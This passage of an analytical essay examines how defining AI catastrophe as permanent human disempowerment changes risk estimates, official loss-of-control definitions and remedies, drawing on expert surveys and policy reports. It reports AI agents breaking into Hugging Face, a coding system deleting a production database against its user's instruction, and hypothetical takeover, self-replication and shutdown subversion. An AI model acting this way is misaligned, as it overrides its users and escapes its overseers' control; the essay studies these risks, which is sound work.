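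The break-in at Hugging Face was visible and had a known date, but people kept their power over the future. Whether it counts as misaligned power-seeking depends on why the agents broke in and what they were trying to gain. If it does, it belongs in the cell for power-seeking that people contained. The incident makes that mechanism look more plausible, but it helps little in estimating how likely people are to lose power by delegating to systems that behave as intended.

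However, the response to an incident can be evidence of how much power people still have. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so the company was still able and willing to interrupt its own work. Suppose that after a similar attack some years later, a company wanted to withdraw its agents but couldn't, because hospitals and banks would stop working without them. Even if the second attack did no more damage than the first, the failure to withdraw the agents would be a much stronger sign that people were losing control of their future.

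## How the definition changes estimates, rules and prevention

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In the first, she and her colleagues asked how likely advanced AI was to have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Grace explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that it was unclear how bad an outcome people had in mind, so she added two questions that were more explicit.

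The general question was how likely people thought "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question covered the same outcomes but named a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew on 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the next round, in which AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals and 2,778 of them, or 15%, responded.

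| Year | Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

### A part that looks likelier than the whole

In both years the median was higher for the narrower cause, which makes no sense as a single set of beliefs. People can lose control of advanced AI only if AI has advanced, so the general question includes every catastrophe that the control question includes. It also includes others, such as a virus that terrorists design with the help of obedient AI. If A is a catastrophe from AI advances and C is one from inability to control AI, then

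P(A) = P(C) + P(A and not C),

and the last term can't be negative. AI Impacts calls the narrower event "necessarily less probable", which is slightly too strong, because the two probabilities would be equal if loss of control were the only way for AI to cause such a catastrophe.

Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted herself. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average, but in 2022 they were small enough for chance to matter. Grace also suspected that the true median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Because people favor round numbers, a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share of people who answered 10% or more in 2023 ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version. The 51.4% must come from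 the control question, the only one with a median of 10%. If two in every hundred people who saw that question had answered below 10% instead, its median would have fallen below 10% too.

Chance became a weaker explanation when the gap appeared again in the larger 2023 samples. The control question's mean was 3.2 percentage points higher that year, and means don't jump between round numbers. The standard deviations in the paper imply a standard error of about 1.2 points for this gap, making it about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points was only about 1.8 standard errors.

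The wording is therefore probably part of the explanation. AI Impacts suggests that one cause is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how well it fits a familiar picture. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. An AI system that nobody can control may likewise be easier to imagine than "AI advances" in general.

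Some respondents may also have misread the control question and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if people couldn't control AI. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance that this would lead to catastrophe, should answer 10%, but would answer 50% if she misread the question this way.

Whatever the explanation, these medians can't be used to calculate the risk from other causes, because subtracting 10% from 5% gives minus 5%. A survey would at least get consistent answers if it asked each person for a total and then asked them to divide it among the possible causes.

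AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median for the general question doubled from 2023 to 10%. The mean rose only about two points, to 18.3%, so the change in the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. The analysis included 1,580 researchers, and the response rate was 10%. Portfolio reports no median for the control question, so we can't tell whether researchers still rated the narrower cause as more likely.

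### What the percentages include

All these questions define the catastrophe by its outcome, but none isolates disempowerment. Two researchers might both answer 10%, one because she expects either extinction or no catastrophe, and the other because he expects people to live on with no say in their future. Some respondents may read "similarly permanent and severe" as excluding relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay rich. The phrase "the human species" also leaves it unclear whether a permanent dictatorship by one man with obedient AI should count.

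Researchers answer differently when asked about mechanisms. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely each of 11 traits was to appear in at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, about 70% of researchers thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

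*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that "concern" in the 2023 version of the same question could reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, or both. A dictatorship might also fall rather than last. The answers therefore don't show which danger is more likely to disempower people permanently, but a definition limited to misaligned AI would exclude dictatorship, which worried more of these researchers.

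Lowering the threshold for a catastrophe can change an estimate as much as changing which causes count. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A catastrophic outcome in that study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For 18 of the risks, the experts estimated more than a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years if the world carried on as usual. Humanity could suffer losses on that scale and still run its own affairs, so these percentages are not comparable with those from AI Impacts.

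Estimates from different groups of people aren't directly comparable either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the general question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The difference can't be attributed to any single factor, because the audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years later, and saw a question with an added parenthesis about AI being "unimpeded".

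AI Impacts has good evidence that worried people didn't dominate its samples. Its *FAQ* reports that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. But even a representative sample can give unstable answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded. Seeing the odds of some other rare events also made their estimates much lower. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys is still weak evidence.

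### Official definitions of loss of control

Official texts usually use the term "loss of control" rather than "disempowerment". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compare two definitions that came from broad consultation. One is in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI. The other is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act and lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. The table's last column defines human disempowerment as used here.

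| | *International AI Safety Report* | EU Code of Practice | Human disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses control or power? | Everyone, since the systems are outside "anyone's control" | "Humans" | Nearly everyone |
| Over what? | One or more general-purpose AI systems | An AI model | Humanity's future |
| What can they no longer do? | Control the systems | Reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Shape what happens to them |
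| How lasting is the loss? | There is "no clear path to regaining control" | The definition sets no minimum | Permanent |
| What causes it? | The definition names no cause | It may come from misalignment, deception, power-seeking and other listed sources | Any cause |

Stix and colleagues point out that some existing AI systems arguably already meet the European definition. A coding system recently wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything, so the user could not reliably direct it. The *International AI Safety Report* wouldn't count this as loss of control, because people easily regained control. That definition is still somewhat unclear about cases where regaining control is possible but extremely difficult and costly.

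The European definition identifies loss of control by something people can no longer do, but it also lists sources, which Barrett and colleagues quote in full. Besides the sources in the table, the list includes self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to having goals changed, and creating or improving AI autonomously. The word "may" makes the list illustrative, so a loss from some other source would still qualify. But nearly every source listed is something an AI model does, and the list doesn't include competition between companies or dependence on automated services. A regulator who used it as a checklist would examine models rather than the institutions that rely on them.

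A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further towards defining loss of control by mechanism. It lists behaviours such as breaking operators' rules, pursuing goals the operators didn't intend and subverting shutdown attempts.

People could lose control of an AI system in the official sense and still keep their power over the future. Suppose a general-purpose AI system copies itself onto thousands of neglected computers, where it does little except use electricity. If nobody can find every copy, the system is outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain that control. The copies would be a nuisance, but governments and voters could still do everything else they did before.

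Humans could also be disempowered without losing control over any particular AI system. In the invented country where elections change nothing, engineers might be able to redirect, retrain or switch off any single model. Each system would pass the European test, yet voters couldn't change the budget, because the plans of all the systems depend on one another. Under an AI-backed dictator, the systems would be under the dictator's control but not the public's. Either situation would count as human disempowerment if it became permanent and spread across the world.

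The *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to gradual disempowerment when it discusses passive loss of control, which Uuk and colleagues describe as delegated decisions becoming too complex or opaque to oversee. That covers part of what the voters have lost, but it would not cover a country whose officials understood every automated decision but could not accept the consequences of making a different one.

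The choice of definition also determines what counts as evidence. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as no longer being able to predict or steer a system reliably. They focus on systems that seek power without anybody intending it, and explicitly exclude passive and delegated losses. An experiment on whether a model deceives its testers is therefore relevant to their review, but a study of whether hospitals could still operate without AI is not. Their "weakly plausible" verdict concerns only unintended power-seeking and doesn't cover human disempowerment in general.

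Regulators have a practical reason to prefer the narrower target. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the view that losing control of AI is itself a harm from the more common view that it is a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. Safety law often regulates hazards because someone can be responsible for each one. A developer can test whether it can shut down its model, but it can't guarantee that elections will still matter in thirty years. However, every developer could meet its obligations while people lost power through the combined effects of all the models, which no single developer is responsible for.

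### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues wrote their playbook to help officials prepare for loss of control. They sort cases by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it has started. They compare stopping the process to interrupting a row of falling dominoes, so it doesn't include repairing the harm already done.

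From these axes they derive three categories. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They set the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a threshold that the American government used in 2011 to identify national-level events.

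To place real examples on the axes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of these ended in extinction, and the others included engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. Most scenarios had several causes, often in a chain, that were largely impossible to separate consistently, so they grouped the scenarios by outcome. This difficulty in separating causes is a practical reason to define catastrophe by its outcome.

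Economic cost is a poor measure of disempowerment. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their 12 scenarios fall along a diagonal and the graph doesn't separate a brief disaster from a mild but lasting one. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these scenarios and acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect proxy. It would fail completely for relative disempowerment, because if the economy grew tenfold while people lost all influence over it, the measured damage could be negative and the loss would not qualify as a deviation.

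The study describes the upper boundary of the graph as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which is very close to human disempowerment. But it excludes disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". It acknowledges that extinction is much easier to price. A method that requires a price will therefore find more extinction scenarios than scenarios in which people survive without power.

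### Illustration: three routes to one outcome

An invented example shows how the choice of definition can change the assessment of a safety measure. Suppose that over the next century an AI takeover has a 5% chance of permanently disempowering nearly everyone, gradual disempowerment has a 4% chance, and an AI-backed dictatorship has a 3% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

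1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) = 11.5%.

This is a little less than the sum, 12%, because more than one could happen. Now suppose researchers develop a reliable test for power-seeking and developers discard the systems that fail it, which halves the chance of a takeover. But governments and companies trust the systems that pass, so they delegate decisions to them faster.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Dictatorship | Total |
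|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 4% | 3% | 11.5% |
| With the test | 2.5% | 4% | 3% | 9.2% |
| With the test and faster delegation | 2.5% | 6% | 3% | 11.1% |

If an analyst defines the catastrophe as a takeover, the test halves the risk, but it lowers the total risk from all routes by only 0.4 percentage points. If faster delegation raised the chance of gradual disempowerment above about 6.5%, the test would make permanent disempowerment more likely overall. An estimate like Carlsmith's could not show this increase because it covers only misaligned power-seeking.

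But the analyst can't tell from the total alone why it has hardly changed. She has to look at each mechanism and notice that trust in the test has sped up delegation. She might then recommend keeping the test and limiting which decisions governments may delegate. If the limits held the chance of gradual disempowerment at 4%, the total would be 9.2%.

Real risks are unlikely to be independent. A war, for example, could make both a coup and hasty delegation more likely. With the original figures, the total would be 12% if no two of the three could happen together, but only 5% if the two smaller risks occurred only alongside a takeover. A change of wording can move real estimates by several points, so nobody could reliably detect a fall of 0.4 points. The calculation is more useful as a reminder to check for side effects than as a way to measure them.

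### Is there a common remedy?

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still find the outcome-based category unhelpful for prevention. Tests for deception won't stop a dictator whose AI systems don't deceive him. Giving several institutions control over military AI may prevent a coup, but it won't stop companies from replacing their staff with AI. If the causes have no common remedy, grouping them could lead to vague advice and divert money from problems that people know how to work on.

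The evidence is also uneven. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to neglect risks with stronger evidence. Gradual disempowerment might get low priority under this rule, because nobody can reproduce a whole economy in a laboratory. But Uuk and colleagues also warn that a risk with complicated causes may seem less well supported than a simpler one that is no more dangerous, and they want regulators to allow for this. Regulators should probably make a larger allowance for gradual disempowerment than for the power-seeking they studied.

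Some measures help against several routes to the loss of human power because they restore human leverage. Suppose a country keeps enough engineers to run its power grid without AI. A misaligned system that controlled the grid couldn't coerce the country by threatening to cut off electricity. A government that regretted delegating too much could replace the systems without blackouts. A would-be dictator would still need engineers, who might refuse to work for him.

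A measure like this can lower the combined risk more than one that works better on a single route. In the example, cutting all three risks by a quarter would leave them at 3.75%, 3% and 2.25%, for a combined risk of 8.7%, compared with 9.2% from halving the largest risk alone.

The playbook contains measures of this kind. Stix and colleagues think researchers understand too little about which capabilities and tendencies make an AI system dangerous, so their measures address where people use it, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. For instance, an operator would give a system only the permissions it needs for its task, and governments would prepare emergency plans. These precautions could limit the damage whether the system was pursuing the wrong goal or had malfunctioned. Stix and colleagues consider this important because malfunctions might happen even if researchers completely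 solved misalignment.

Some increases in human control help against one route to catastrophe but not another. A single switch that let a president turn off all the AI in a country would be useful during an AI takeover, but it would also let him cripple any company, court or newspaper that depended on AI. Several institutions could share control of the switch, but they might then respond too slowly to a fast attack. A sufficiently capable AI might also get around any backup people had prepared. Keeping engineers on standby for emergencies also costs money, so competition would push companies and governments to dismiss them.

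The sceptic is right that no remedy works for every route to catastrophe, and each route needs some measures of its own. But in every route, people lose the means to refuse, replace or reverse what others have decided, and some of those means are the same across routes.

### Job displacement as a loss of power

Unemployment could count as a catastrophic risk if catastrophe is defined by the loss of human power. At a Senate hearing, Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have meant its effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked the remark. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone finds the mockery reasonable but thinks job loss and threats to human existence may be more closely related than they seem. She draws on *Gradual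 Disempowerment* to argue that if AI did almost all work, people might have very little control over the resources they need to survive.

Defining catastrophe by the loss of human power changes which remedies look adequate. A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) might solve the problem of lost income, but it wouldn't solve the loss of power, because people would depend on whoever provides the payment. Whittlestone suggests looking for economic and political arrangements that tie power less closely to work, though she says she isn't an economist and doesn't know what they would be.

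The definition also changes which jobs matter. Suppose AI replaces 50,000 call-centre workers and 500 people who operate the power grid. The call-centre workers would lose far more in total wages, but losing the grid operators could do more to stop people from ever reversing their dependence on AI. For this reason, Whittlestone raises the possibility of keeping humans in certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure. If the only aim were to help individuals, there would be no reason to protect a grid operator before a call-centre worker.

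The reclassification might also bring new people to the problem. Whittlestone wonders whether researchers who worry about extreme risks have neglected job displacement because they don't see it as their subject. She also sees a possible alliance with groups concerned about the marginalization of disabled people or people who struggle with technology, since both sides need to work out what kinds of power a good life requires and how people could have them without a job.

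One reader objected that nobody can list everything the human mind might do. Reading and programming were once new skills, and people using AI may find others that nobody can yet imagine. This is a good reason to doubt that people will run out of new kinds of work, but they would keep their economic power only while employers needed them to do it. That wouldn't be long if AI could soon do the new work better and more cheaply.

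Most job losses would not come close to causing permanent disempowerment, and calling every round of redundancies an existential risk would make the term useless. Treating job displacement as an extreme risk makes sense only if AI replaces people in nearly all work and they have no other source of leverage, such as votes that still count or property they can still direct. A government could therefore treat an ordinary rise in unemployment as an income problem, while still checking whether people could take back each kind of work if they needed to.
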